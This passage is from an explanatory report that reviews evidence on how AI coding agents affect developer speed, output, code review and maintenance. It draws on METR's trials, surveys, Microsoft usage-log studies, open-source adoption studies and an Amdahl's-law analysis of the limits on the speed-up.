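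METR calls these results unreliable and thinks they are probably too low. The trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

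An experiment can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, or by 40%. But if the developer submits only the five tasks that AI does not help with, the experiment will find no effect. Randomisation cannot correct for this because it only balances the tasks that enter the trial.

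METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to keep people who disliked the conditions. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, and could not easily say how long each task had taken. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, and not all of them lead to an underestimate. Some developers chose tasks that agents do well, and the time saved on those tasks may overstate the value of the work.

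The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is not a reliable measure of one year's progress, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, for a third of the pay and with a more selective list of tasks. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and treats the trial data as very weak evidence of the size of the change.

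*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied within the sample, which helps show whether the missing tasks and people could make a big difference. AI cut time by 6% across the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The developers therefore had some sense of where AI would help, which supports METR's worry about the tasks they held back. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger gap, which tends to overstate the difference. The estimated savings for individual developers reached 25%.

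TFD then tried a rough correction. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest effects in the data. The estimated saving rose to about 20%. This helps show how far METR's figures could move under fairly strong assumptions, but it is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. For example, AI would save 90% of the time on a job that takes twenty hours without it and two with it, far more than the largest individual estimate.

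### What developers say about their own speed

People report much larger gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

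The two kinds of question can have different correct answers. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer by hand and matters little to the project, so without AI the researcher would never have built it. Suppose she spent 40 hours a week on analysis before AI. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Her week's output would now take 130 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she works more than three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth as much as ten hours of her old analysis, the value of her week, measured in hours of that analysis, has risen from 40 to 50, or 1.25 times.

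This is especially likely with internal tools, because many of them used to go unbuilt. The value figure is more useful to a company deciding how many developers to hire, although respondents probably find it harder to judge.

Even the lower figure may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may be better calibrated, or may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven respondents who answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work for only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

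On the other hand, respondents' answers about money were broadly consistent with large gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR puts little weight on this because the answers varied wildly and the question was hypothetical.

Developers overestimated their speed by about 40 percentage points in 2025, but subtracting that amount from the survey results would be a mistake. The only study METR knows of that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people is its own trial of 16 developers. The 2026 survey covered different people with better tools. The survey and the second trial also probably err in opposite directions, because people who like AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it and were more likely to stay out of a trial that restricted their use of it.

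Reports of gains were also common before the latest agents. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025, while METR's first trial was under way. Of them, 44 reported a productivity gain of at least 25%, including 26 who reported at least 50%. The survey cannot show whether they were right, and their work may have suited AI better than the open-source projects in that trial did.

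The wider literature suggests that self-reports are generally more positive than objective measures, though less so than in METR's trial. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. In the papers that set out to study productivity, 71% of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of the objective results. These percentages weigh every result equally, so a small gain counts as much as a large one, and a paper that reported more results counts more heavily.

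The wording of survey questions accounts for some of the optimism. A common question is whether developers agree that AI has improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees may have noticed no change or may have become slower, and the answer doesn't show which.

Wittig and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the studies measured different things. They counted 187 measures of productivity or related factors, such as lines of code, pull requests, code quality and job satisfaction, and a typical paper used about five. Researchers even measured time differently. Some timed whole tasks and others parts of tasks, some used a clock and others a rating scale, and some measured how long a pull request waited for approval. A tool could therefore look good on one measure of time and bad on another, for example if a developer wrote a change in half the time but waited longer for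 a colleague to review it.

The studies were just as patchy in covering circumstances that might change the result. Across 27 papers on productivity, the review found 44 such factors, including experience and task difficulty, but the median paper discussed one. Nearly half of the 44 appeared only in METR's 2025 paper. When two studies get different results, it is therefore hard to tell whether their findings about AI conflict or the difference comes from testing different people on different work.

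### Experiments with current agents

There is still little randomised evidence on coding agents. Developers in METR's first trial could use Cursor's agent, but it was an early agent with models that are now well out of date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) stated that existing productivity studies had tested completion and chat tools, which is slightly too broad given METR's trial. Newer evidence often comes from company records rather than experiments, as in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of command-line agents at Microsoft.

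*(Im)Paired Programming*, a user study from July 2026, compared building a website with an agent with writing most of the code by hand. Participants then answered questions about their code and tried to extend it. Agents improved productivity but left people with a poorer understanding of what they had built. The 2022 Copilot experiment ended its measurement when the code passed its tests, so it could not have detected this effect on understanding.

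METR has suggested several ways to deal with developers' refusal to work without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to go without it, but would cost more per hour. Researchers could have each developer use AI for all tasks or none, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks but make it even harder to recruit people for the group without AI. They could also go back to assigning tasks, but this would be less realistic than letting developers choose their own work.

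A Stanford team took the last route in August 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to one of three groups: 849 without AI, 2,977 with GitHub Copilot limited to Anthropic's small Haiku model, and 2,980 with Copilot and the larger Sonnet and Opus models as well as Haiku. The team expected about 5,000 of them to attend and spend a day on 14 programming tasks, and planned to score their code with tests they could not see. It has registered its hypotheses but has not yet posted results.

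The design deals with several weaknesses of the earlier trials. The tasks add features to an internal document-management program whose code has never been public, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training. The company removed employees' existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned which group they were in only when they logged in. This kept people from skipping the experiment to avoid working without AI, although some may have put in less effort once they learned they were in that group.

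The researchers also vary how they describe the tasks. Participants spend half of the day working from a formal specification with every rule written out, and the other half working from an interview in which someone without technical training explains the same requirements in everyday language. The team predicts that AI will help less with the interviews, because a person must first work out what the speaker wants. The developer of the approval tool has to do much the same with the finance department.

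About 2,550 of the participants work in roles such as sales and marketing and usually have no formal coding skills. All of them get AI, and the researchers assume that they would have scored zero without it. That is probably close to the truth for most of them, but the trial has no randomised comparison for the people most likely to be building their first tool. The team also dropped every candidate task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt using the written specification. This keeps the test from being too easy, but it excludes the kind of simple job on which an agent saves the most time.

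## What do companies' own records show about output?

Companies that write software keep a dated record of every pull request, and some also log which AI tools each developer used each day. Researchers can use these records to follow thousands of developers through months of ordinary work with recent tools, without asking anyone to give up AI. The drawback is that the developers chose whether and when to use the tools.

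Growth in output is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) reports the number of merged pull requests in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The average rose from 38 a month in the project's first eight months, in 2023, to 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. Coding agents spread over the same period, but so did the use of language models, and by the end an average of 274 people a month were contributing. It is unknown how much of the 21-fold growth came from AI.

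### Comparisons without random assignment

One method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares how output changed among people who adopted a tool with how it changed among people who didn't. Suppose adopters went from 4 merged pull requests a month to 5, while non-adopters went from 3 to 3.3. Adopters already merged more before they had the tool, so comparing 5 with 3.3 would overstate its effect. If their output would have grown by 10% without the tool, as non-adopters' did, they would have reached 4.4, so the tool raised their output by about 14% (5 ÷ 4.4). This method removes the effect of anything that changes both groups alike, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline. It fails if something else changes the adopters' output at the same time, for example if people try a new tool because they are about to start a big project.

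Researchers can also compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light or no use. This controls for skill, seniority and taste for new tools, which hardly change from week to week. But the work itself does change. A developer who spends a week writing a new feature will probably use an agent on more days, and finish more pull requests, than in a week of planning meetings, even if the agent doesn't make her any faster.

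### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used both approaches to study Microsoft's engineers in early 2026. The company was offering two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which developers run by typing commands in a text window. The engineers had been able to use other forms of Copilot for years, including an agent inside their code editors. The study therefore measures what command-line agents added to existing AI tools, and the gain over working without AI could be larger.

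To compare adopters with non-users, the researchers took as adopters the engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026 and had recently been merging code. They also sampled engineers who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average daily output. They then fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to estimate how the adopters' output usually moved with that of the ten groups. They used this model and the groups' output after 5 January to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the agents. This kind of prediction is called a synthetic control.

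Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers then reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. A large effect on this placebo date would have meant that adopters were pulling ahead before they had the agents, but the estimate was −1.1%. Its interval runs from −10.6% to 8.6%, so the test could have missed a bias of several percentage points. It also can't rule out an event that affected only the adopters in January, such as the launch of a product that many of them worked on.

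The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance. The data end on 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences.

In the same-person comparison, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. The 50.1% probably overstates the effect of the agents, because the calculation adjusts for the person and the calendar week but not for how much the person worked that week. An engineer who takes Thursday and Friday off is unlikely to use an agent on five days and will probably also merge less code.

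*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), an earlier Microsoft study, did adjust for working time. It followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks in 2025, when they used Copilot mainly inside code editors. The researchers used logs of active time in editors and web browsers to compare weeks with similar amounts of both. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks without it, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of heavy use. These levels were based on the number of prompts, suggestions and acceptances. When the researchers counted days of use instead, the top figure rose to 54%. They think days of use largely reflect days spent coding, which is another reason to be wary of the 50.1%.

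Heilman and colleagues also tested several other explanations for the gain:

- **Smaller pieces.** If engineers were cutting the same work into more pull requests, the gain should be concentrated in small ones. It was largest, at 70%, for those that touched seven or more files.
- **Easier work.** Leaving out changes that touched only documentation and settings raised the gain to 58%.
- **Team deadlines.** An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates in the same week.
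- **General enthusiasm for AI.** Use of Microsoft's AI features in programs such as Word and Outlook predicted almost no change in pull requests.

The test for smaller pieces is less convincing because AI tends to write longer code. A change that once touched five files might now touch eight, which would move it into the group with the largest gain. Engineers may also use Copilot more in weeks when the coding is easier in ways that a list of file types doesn't capture.

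The results of both studies depend on who chose to use the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, and 31% higher odds of sticking with it, than those who had created none. Coworkers' use mattered more, with the odds of trying it roughly tripling where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it. The comparisons account for steady differences in output between people, but they can't show what would happen if a company pushed the agents on engineers who had so far ignored them. The 24% comes from people who were using an agent in the first week.

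Less experienced developers seemed to gain more in the early Copilot experiments, but at Microsoft both the newest and the longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between. The researchers excluded people with less than six months at the company, but those in their first year may still have been settling in and would have merged more code each month even without the tool.

The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, one of the two agents, and encourages its staff to use AI. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used it, compared with 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better. The researchers did not assign the agents at random, so the gap is poor evidence of which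 one is better.

### A gain that faded in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor code editor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It compares them with 1,380 projects that had never visibly used Cursor, matched by programming language and history of activity.

Commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request, rose by 55% in the first month and by 15% in the second. Lines added were three to five times as high in the first month. Both gains disappeared after two months. Commits were up by an average of 2.6% over the whole period after adoption, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

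Meanwhile, the code became harder to follow. A standard measure of complexity, which rises with features such as nested conditions, was 41.6% higher on average after adoption. (A later passage in the paper gives 25%, which does not match its results.) Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%. Larger programs tend to have more complexity and more warnings. In a second analysis that accounted more closely for how fast each project was growing, Cursor raised complexity by only 9% and had no clear effect on warnings.

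The gain faded, He and colleagues think, because many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Their data offer some support for this: output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The code also became more complex, which makes it slower to change, but they calculate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the initial gain, and it rose far less than that. If they are right, the fading reflects how long people kept using the tool more than how much it helped them while they used it.

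In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), then studied agents that submit their own pull requests. They separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that had already used an AI code editor. Commits rose by 36% on average where the agent came first, and stayed higher for at least six months, compared with a 3% rise where an editor came first. Complexity increased in both groups, by 35% and 43%.

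Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot for years and still gained from agents, so the 3% may not mean that agents add little for developers who already have AI. The 3% is also imprecise because it comes from just 117 projects and 73 comparison projects. Its standard error implies an interval from about −14% to 23%. In projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already unusually high two months before the agent arrived, so the agent can't be responsible for all of the increase.

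### Studies that found little change

Some organisations saw no clear rise in output. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Stray and colleagues of two years of activity in 703 code repositories at NAV IT, a public-sector technology organisation in Norway. Copilot users committed more code than non-users, but they had done so even before they had Copilot. Their activity did not rise significantly after they adopted it, although they felt more productive.

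This result fits the pattern of self-reports being more positive than measurements, but it is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. The study had 39 developers, according to Murphy-Hill and colleagues. Even the early Copilot experiments, with thousands of developers, gave imprecise estimates, so a study this small could easily miss a 20% gain.

Sesari and colleagues studied 199 developers who mentioned a disability in their public profiles, comparing their output before and after Copilot became free to everyone on GitHub in December 2024. They found no broad rise or fall, but they could not see who had used Copilot. If a quarter of the developers started using it and became 24% more productive, average output would rise by only 6%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a group that small.

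### Why the results differ

The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined usage logs from Microsoft with public activity on GitHub. It covered more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. Because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, the study matched each adopter with a developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. The table compares its results for agents that work alongside a developer with those of the other studies.

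| Study | Tool | What it follows | Sign of AI use | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | Microsoft engineers | Usage logs | 24% more merged pull requests |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in code editors, 2025 | Microsoft engineers, week by week | Usage logs | 41% more completed pull requests in heaviest weeks |
| Demirer and colleagues | Agents alongside the developer, 2025 | GitHub developers | Usage logs and traces in public code | 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests |
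| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–25 | Open-source projects | Settings files | 3% more commits (not significant) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Several agents, 2024–25 | Open-source projects | Agents' pull requests | 36% more commits, or 3% after an earlier AI editor |

Newer tools account for some of the variation. Using the same method throughout, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 36% among developers who started using Copilot in 2022, when it only completed code, and by 109% among those who started using agents in 2025. The gain for the earliest Claude Code users also grew sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025.

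But a better model doesn't always lead to more merged code. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* found that the share of their pull requests that these users merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval that includes zero. It also found that, in ordinary upgrades to newer models in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. One plausible reason is that developers mostly gave their agents work that the older models could already do. These findings don't contradict the Microsoft result, because everyone in these comparisons had a capable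 agent throughout.

Results also depend on whether researchers track people or projects. If an agent helps a developer finish her work on one project early and she spends the spare time on another, her output rises while the first project's stays the same. A project's total also includes contributors who never use the new tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think this difference partly explains why the gain they measured lasted while the one measured for Cursor faded, since a project's average falls as use spreads from its most enthusiastic developers to less interested ones.

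The way researchers calculate an average can make a large difference too. Demirer and colleagues measure each developer's percentage change and then average the percentages. Suppose one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4, and another from 50 to 55. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but together they produce only 13% more. Many GitHub users commit very little code, and they had the largest percentage gains. Among the most active quarter of developers, commits rose by 62% instead of 109%. Even that may be too high, because people often adopt tools during busy spells. The same method gave a lasting rise of 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI, though Docker itself may have made them somewhat more productive.

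Finally, AI use is hard to detect from outside a company. An agent's work often appears under the developer's own name. In vLLM, accounts registered as bots submitted fewer than 0.2% of merged pull requests, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much of the code AI wrote. He and colleagues relied on Cursor settings files that developers had saved with their projects. Such a file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not that anyone kept using it. Projects without one may have used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect too small. But developers who save a settings file may be unusually committed users, which would make it too large.

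Demirer and colleagues found that commits on GitHub rose by 199% among Claude Code users, whom they identified by a public settings file, and by 43% among users of Copilot's agent in code editors, whom they identified from usage logs. At Microsoft, where logs identified the users of both command-line agents, Copilot's users had the larger gain. The products and measures are not identical, but such a large reversal suggests that these rankings depend heavily on who the users are. For a company whose engineers already have AI in their editors, Microsoft's 24% is a more useful guide than the GitHub figures, at least for the engineers most eager to use an agent.

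### What a merged pull request measures

Developers often merge their own code without anyone else's approval. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* examined 2,019 pull requests from public projects and found that 95% were merged by the developer who opened them. In 90% of cases no other account had approved the change, and the typical time between opening and merging was under half an hour. A merge in these projects mainly shows that the developer considered the work finished. Before upgrading to a better model, developers were also already merging about 95% of their pull requests within a week, so the upgrade could not raise that share by much. At Microsoft, where engineers regularly review one another's code, a merge is probably a stronger sign of quality.

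Counting merges also treats a one-line correction and a new payment system as equal. Counting lines of code has the opposite fault of rewarding length. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers who used JetBrains code editors, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. Developers in an accompanying survey thought AI had made them more productive but had otherwise changed little about the way they worked. The log data and several of the researchers came from JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools.

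Estimates of how much AI raises output can vary more with the measure used than with the tool. Demirer and colleagues found that among the GitHub developers who adopted agents, lines changed rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can install, so it is closer to a finished product than a commit is. The researchers think the gain shrinks closer to release because people still have to review changes, fit them together and decide what to publish. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, meaning that extra code is worth little without extra human work. The figure for releases is the least certain of the four, since most developers in the data had no earlier releases to compare with. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's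 Codex or Copilot's agent in code editors.

Some of the extra pull requests are for work that nobody would otherwise have done. After a training event at Microsoft, one engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that agents allowed "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". That engineer's change was to split a huge test project into five files. Such work may save time later, or it may have gone undone because it wasn't worth much. The researchers accept that more merged code does not by itself justify the cost of the tokens. For an internal tool like the purchase-approval form, a better measure would be the hours it saves the 30 people who use it. None of these studies measured that, and Demirer and colleagues note that their data exclude internal software.

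## Which costs remain when code is cheap?

The approval tool took 120 hours to build by hand and 25 hours with an agent. Twenty of those 25 hours were spent on work other than coding, so even if the agent had written the code instantly, the build would have been only six times faster than by hand.

### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and coding makes up a share *s* of it. If coding becomes *k* times faster, it takes *s*/*k*, while everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The whole job therefore becomes

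1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. As *k* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*) but never passes it.

For the approval tool, *s* is 100/120 and *k* is 20, so the build becomes 4.8 times faster. In a large product, coding is a much smaller share of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the total, and the rest is review, requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation.

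| | Approval tool (*s* = 0.83) | Large product (*s* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 2 times faster | 1.71 times faster overall | 1.18 |
| Coding 20 times faster | 4.80 | 1.40 |
| Coding takes no time | 6.00 | 1.43 |

Small tools have become cheaper by more than large systems mainly because coding makes up more of the work. A developer who can settle the rules with one person in finance spends most of her time on the program. On a large product, dozens of people have to agree on a change and fit it into old code. Better agents won't help the large product much, since going from a twentyfold speed-up in coding to instant coding raises its overall speed-up only from 1.40 times to 1.43 times.

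Company records fit this pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Adopting AI raised developers' output of pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. A system's connections matter as well as its size. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a benchmark in which agents still had difficulty configuring and connecting business systems with many parts. A small tool that has to exchange data with five old systems may therefore behave more like a large one.

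Estimates of *s* vary widely. A 2019 paper found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study, which would cap the speed-up at between 1.1 and 2.6 times. But these figures cover a developer's whole week, including meetings unrelated to any particular program, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one small tool.

The formula also assumes that the other work takes as long as before. If AI halved the 20 hours of other work on the approval tool, the build would take 15 hours and be 8 times faster. If AI-written code needed enough extra checking to raise the 20 hours to 30, the build would be only 3.4 times faster.

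### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that the work before and after coding will be hard to automate. They divide software work into deciding what to build, designing and coding it, and delivering the result, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. Agents have reduced the work in the second part, but somebody still has to work out what users, managers and regulators need, and somebody has to understand the finished program well enough to answer for it. As evidence, they cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increased the amount of code on GitHub far more than the number of releases.

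The idea goes back to Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, from 40 years ago. Brooks separated the difficulty of specifying exactly what a program should do from the difficulties that clumsy tools create. Better tools remove only the second kind. By the formula above, removing all the tool-related difficulties could make the job ten times faster only if they had taken up at least 90% of the time.

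Narayanan and Kapoor mean their argument to hold even if models improve. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to do the same, so the decision no longer gives a company an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Even if AI became reliable enough to release software unsupervised, societies could still choose to hold people accountable through law, policy and professional norms.

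The argument about competition is more convincing for commercial products than for internal tools, because customers don't choose a supplier for the quality of its approvals form. If an agent proposes sensible rules for laptops and absent managers, the finance department may simply accept them. Accountability matters more in the office example, because an auditor may well ask who authorised a payment.

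In July 2026 Narayanan presented a picture of software work in which deciding and delivering grew as coding shrank. Fortune (2026) inferred that these kinds of human work are growing. That doesn't follow if the picture shows shares of total work. In the approval tool, work other than coding rose from 17% of the hours to 80%, though the time spent on it did not increase.

Agents now do more than write code. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading tool that Weber built in three working days without writing any code by hand. The AI drafted the feature descriptions, the specifications, the code and the tests. Weber told it what she wanted and approved or rejected what it produced.

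Conditions were close to ideal because Weber was the developer, the user and the grading expert, and never had to wait for anyone else's opinion. Checking still delayed the project. A report for students met its specification and passed its tests, but it contained checkboxes instead of the readable feedback students needed. Four other features passed their tests but failed in use, because the tests relied on stand-ins for the browser and the language model. In the worst case, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests had passed despite this fault, which was found by a person looking at the screen.

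Putting the tool on a server brought different problems. The installation software removed the dollar signs from an encoded password, and a missing component broke the export page. Real exam data had to stay in Switzerland, so the first host could not be used for it. Once Weber had instructions that covered the fixes, a first installation took about 30 minutes and an update took five. Weber and colleagues think a grading expert without her engineering background might have got stuck at this stage or released something insecure.

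Agents can shorten the work of specifying and testing, and a developer with a current agent may need fewer than the 20 hours in the approval tool example. But somebody still has to recognise a wrong result, which is harder when the person running the agent is not the one who knows the rules.

### Who reviews the code?

Some companies have stopped reviewing code by hand. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the Debian software project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

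The mid-sized software company that He and colleagues studied came to rely much more on AI for code review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per engineer as before, although the researchers attribute only about a 50% increase to individual developers' use of AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers commented fell from 39% to 21%.

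Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a quick bug fix. This is the best evidence for the view that delivery can be automated too. But these measures are crude, because they don't capture security holes that nobody has noticed or code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

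AI review has not obviously reduced the work of human reviewers. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people who review code at a large software company, and those who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which could hide a benefit. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

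The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At the $100 an hour in the approval example, that costs $600 to $1,000 per developer each week. AI reviewers may also have less influence on the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. The conversations led to related code changes more often when people reviewed code written by people than when AI agents took part.

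### Does AI make upkeep cheaper?

Once the approval tool is running, the office has to keep it working. In March the company raises managers' spending limits. In June the accounting system changes its date format and requests stop arriving. In September the developer leaves. In November someone notices that requests from the Leeds office skip the second approver, and no one knows whether this is intentional.

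Maintenance has long been the largest cost of most software. ISBSG put its share at 65% to 85%. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that about 90% of the software life cycle relates to maintenance. Such figures usually count new features as well as repairs, so a high share can mean that a program was useful enough that people kept extending it.

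AI could raise the cost of upkeep by producing code that is hard to change, or lower it by making the changes itself. The cleanest experiment with people on the first possibility is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had developers add a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without, then randomly assigned new developers to extend one of the results without AI. With 151 participants across both stages, the study found no significant difference in time taken or code quality between the new developers who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended the rest. The experiment ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the developers using AI had probably read most of the code it wrote.

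Records of files written by agents don't show a burden either. Sawada and colleagues compared 508 of these files with 508 written by people in the same 100 open-source projects. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to agents' files and 17% of the changes to people's files. The agents' code may have been sound, but developers may also have avoided code they didn't understand, or nobody may have been using it.

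People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, according to the account names. The agents' actual share was probably higher, since their work often appears under a developer's name. The observation period ended in January 2026, and developers delegate more to agents now.

Experiments in which agents maintain the code have had less encouraging results. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed parts of existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, then gave agents a further task on either the rewritten code or the human original. Across 1,377 tasks and four models, agents usually did worse on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although in a few comparisons they did as well or better. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors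 explained more of the gap than standard measures of complexity, which explained little.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three real maintenance jobs from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on the later jobs was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' work. In about two-thirds of cases, the agents' work already failed tests for earlier jobs, and later agents almost never fixed those failures. The disadvantage disappeared where all the earlier tests passed.

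The two studies disagree on this point, because Patel and colleagues found a penalty even in code that had passed its tests. They used models from 2025 and some larger programs, where tests may miss more. The projects in the later study had a median of 1,744 lines, much closer to the size of an office tool. Its agents ran on two cheaper models and had no access to the tests used to grade their code. An office that keeps good tests and has its agent run them after every change would probably get better results than that study found.

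Agents can also do upkeep well under supervision. In the exam-grading project, the AI split a file that had grown to 2,434 lines into seven parts over several sessions. It kept no memory between sessions, so Weber relied on 492 tests to catch anything the split broke and on a note listing the remaining work. But the AI had advised her against moving the grading rules into one place, calling it over-engineering. When she added a second way of grading that afternoon, about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results because each had its own copy of the rules.

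Programmers call the extra work that such shortcuts create later technical debt, and an agent makes it easy to take on. The open-source projects that adopted Cursor, for example, ended up with more complex code. An office can limit this debt by asking the agent to keep the approval rules in one place, with a test and a written reason for each, which would also have settled the question about Leeds.

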